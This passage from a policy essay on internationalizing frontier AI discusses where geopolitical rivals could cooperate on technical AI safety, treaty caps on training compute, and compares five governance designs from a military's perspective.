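Rivals have sometimes helped each other handle a dangerous technology safely. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the bombs, and Americans were safer if Soviet bombs had them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this example and looks for similar opportunities in AI.

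Much safety work is less self-contained than a lock. For example, training a model to produce answers that people rate highly usually makes it both better behaved and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues therefore ask whether cooperation on each research topic could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

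They compare four areas and think two are easier. One is research on verification, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. Checking a fact that a country has already declared need not teach anyone how to build a better model. The Open Skies Treaty worked on a similar principle, since members could fly over one another's territory only with certified cameras of an agreed resolution. The other is writing shared protocols, which mostly put into words what all sides already know. Examples include a common definition of an AI incident, or standards for protecting model weights that do not reveal how any particular laboratory protects its own.

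Shared infrastructure is harder because a joint computing cluster for safety research could also be used to train a dangerous model, and one partner could tamper with the cluster. Evaluations are also difficult, because testers have to learn how to get a model's best performance to find out the worst it can do. Telling earlier language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. A joint test of cyberattack skills could pass on such techniques, while a joint test for false or biased answers would reveal much less.

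Even the easier areas carry risks. An engineer who helps design inspection equipment could build in a flaw that later lets his country cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such equipment in the open and paying outsiders to find faults in it. Work on hardware checks could also require detailed knowledge of a rival's chips. Companies and governments also often bend technical standards to their own advantage.

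The researchers acknowledge that their list of four areas is incomplete and that they did not study how much benefit each would bring. They do not mean that rivals should avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations. They reasoned from examples and did not measure what leaked from real collaborations. Many such collaborations are available to study. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers have no foreign co-author.

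For a defence ministry, this is the least threatening of the five designs. Armed forces keep their models, nobody can cut off their access, and no one has to separate military from civilian use. Some secrets remain at risk, though a government can choose topics that avoid most of them. But it also achieves the least, because every country would still own its frontier AI and could develop it as fast as it liked. It may be most useful as preparation for a later agreement. Scientists from both sides could build and attack an inspection device together, as they did with the nuclear measurements of 1988, so that the technology would be ready when needed.

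### Equal limits without a joint project

Under equal limits, each country would keep its own models and companies, and a treaty would cap the computing power that any of them could use for training. That would answer the fear of being cut off from existing models. The cap would also apply regardless of a model's purpose, so there would be no need to separate military from civilian use. However, inspectors would still need access to secret data halls, and armed forces would lose their steady supply of better models.

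Finke points out that models would continue to improve under a cap, because developers find better training data and more efficient methods. If efficiency doubled every year, a training run at the same limit would achieve as much after four years as one 16 times larger would have at the start. That would reassure a general who feared being stuck with an old model, but alarm anyone who wanted the cap to keep AI at a safe level. Scher and colleagues would restrict some research for this reason, but inspectors would find research much harder to police than chips.

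A partner could also regain a veto over the decision to raise the cap, since a country that wanted its rival held back could refuse to agree. Finke found that none of the earlier treaties he surveyed sets out conditions for ending the whole agreement. He proposes a fixed first period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for safe development. He expects governments to see an expert council with such powers as a limit on their sovereignty, and to be more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little of it. A right to withdraw would help, but with the four months' notice he suggests, the cap would last only until one great power lost patience and left.

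Barnett and Scher's version of this approach leads to a complete halt. They rate it better than any other future they consider, with a low risk of war, misuse and loss of control, but they also call it difficult to implement and incomplete as a strategy. Equal limits would be a poor substitute for people who want internationalization to share power and profits, because the countries that have frontier AI today would keep it and the others would be forbidden to build their own.

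### The five designs compared

The ratings below are inferences about a large military that already uses frontier AI, such as the U.S. military. The disruption column covers both the move to a new arrangement and the supply of later models.

| Design | Disruption of current work | Cut-off in a crisis | Separating military from civilian use | Exposure of secrets | Cost to the project's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
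| Military exemption | Answered, if forces keep their own suppliers | Answered on the same condition | Left, since someone must define "military" | Mostly answered | Very high: the most dangerous uses escape control |
| National copies | Partly answered | Answered for models already delivered | Avoided, if members may use copies as they like | Answered for prompts, worse for weights | High: no recall, more theft, weaker safeguards |
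| Allies only | Mostly answered for the US | Partly answered | Left, though allies may permit both | Partly answered | High if the aim is to end the race with China |
| Safety research only | Answered | Answered | Mostly avoided | Mostly answered | Very high: ownership and racing do not change |
| Equal limits | Left for future models | Answered for current models | Answered | Left | Low for slowing the race, high for sharing control |

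Governments could combine several of these designs. The Pentagon would probably be most willing to accept a project among allies that gave each member a copy of every deployed model and did not restrict military use, with a separate programme of verification research that included China. To keep the project from becoming the arms race it was meant to prevent, its members would need to cap the training of military models as well, and eventually persuade China to accept the same cap. The American armed forces would then have to admit inspectors from a rival to their classified data centres, which every exemption in the first table was written to avoid.
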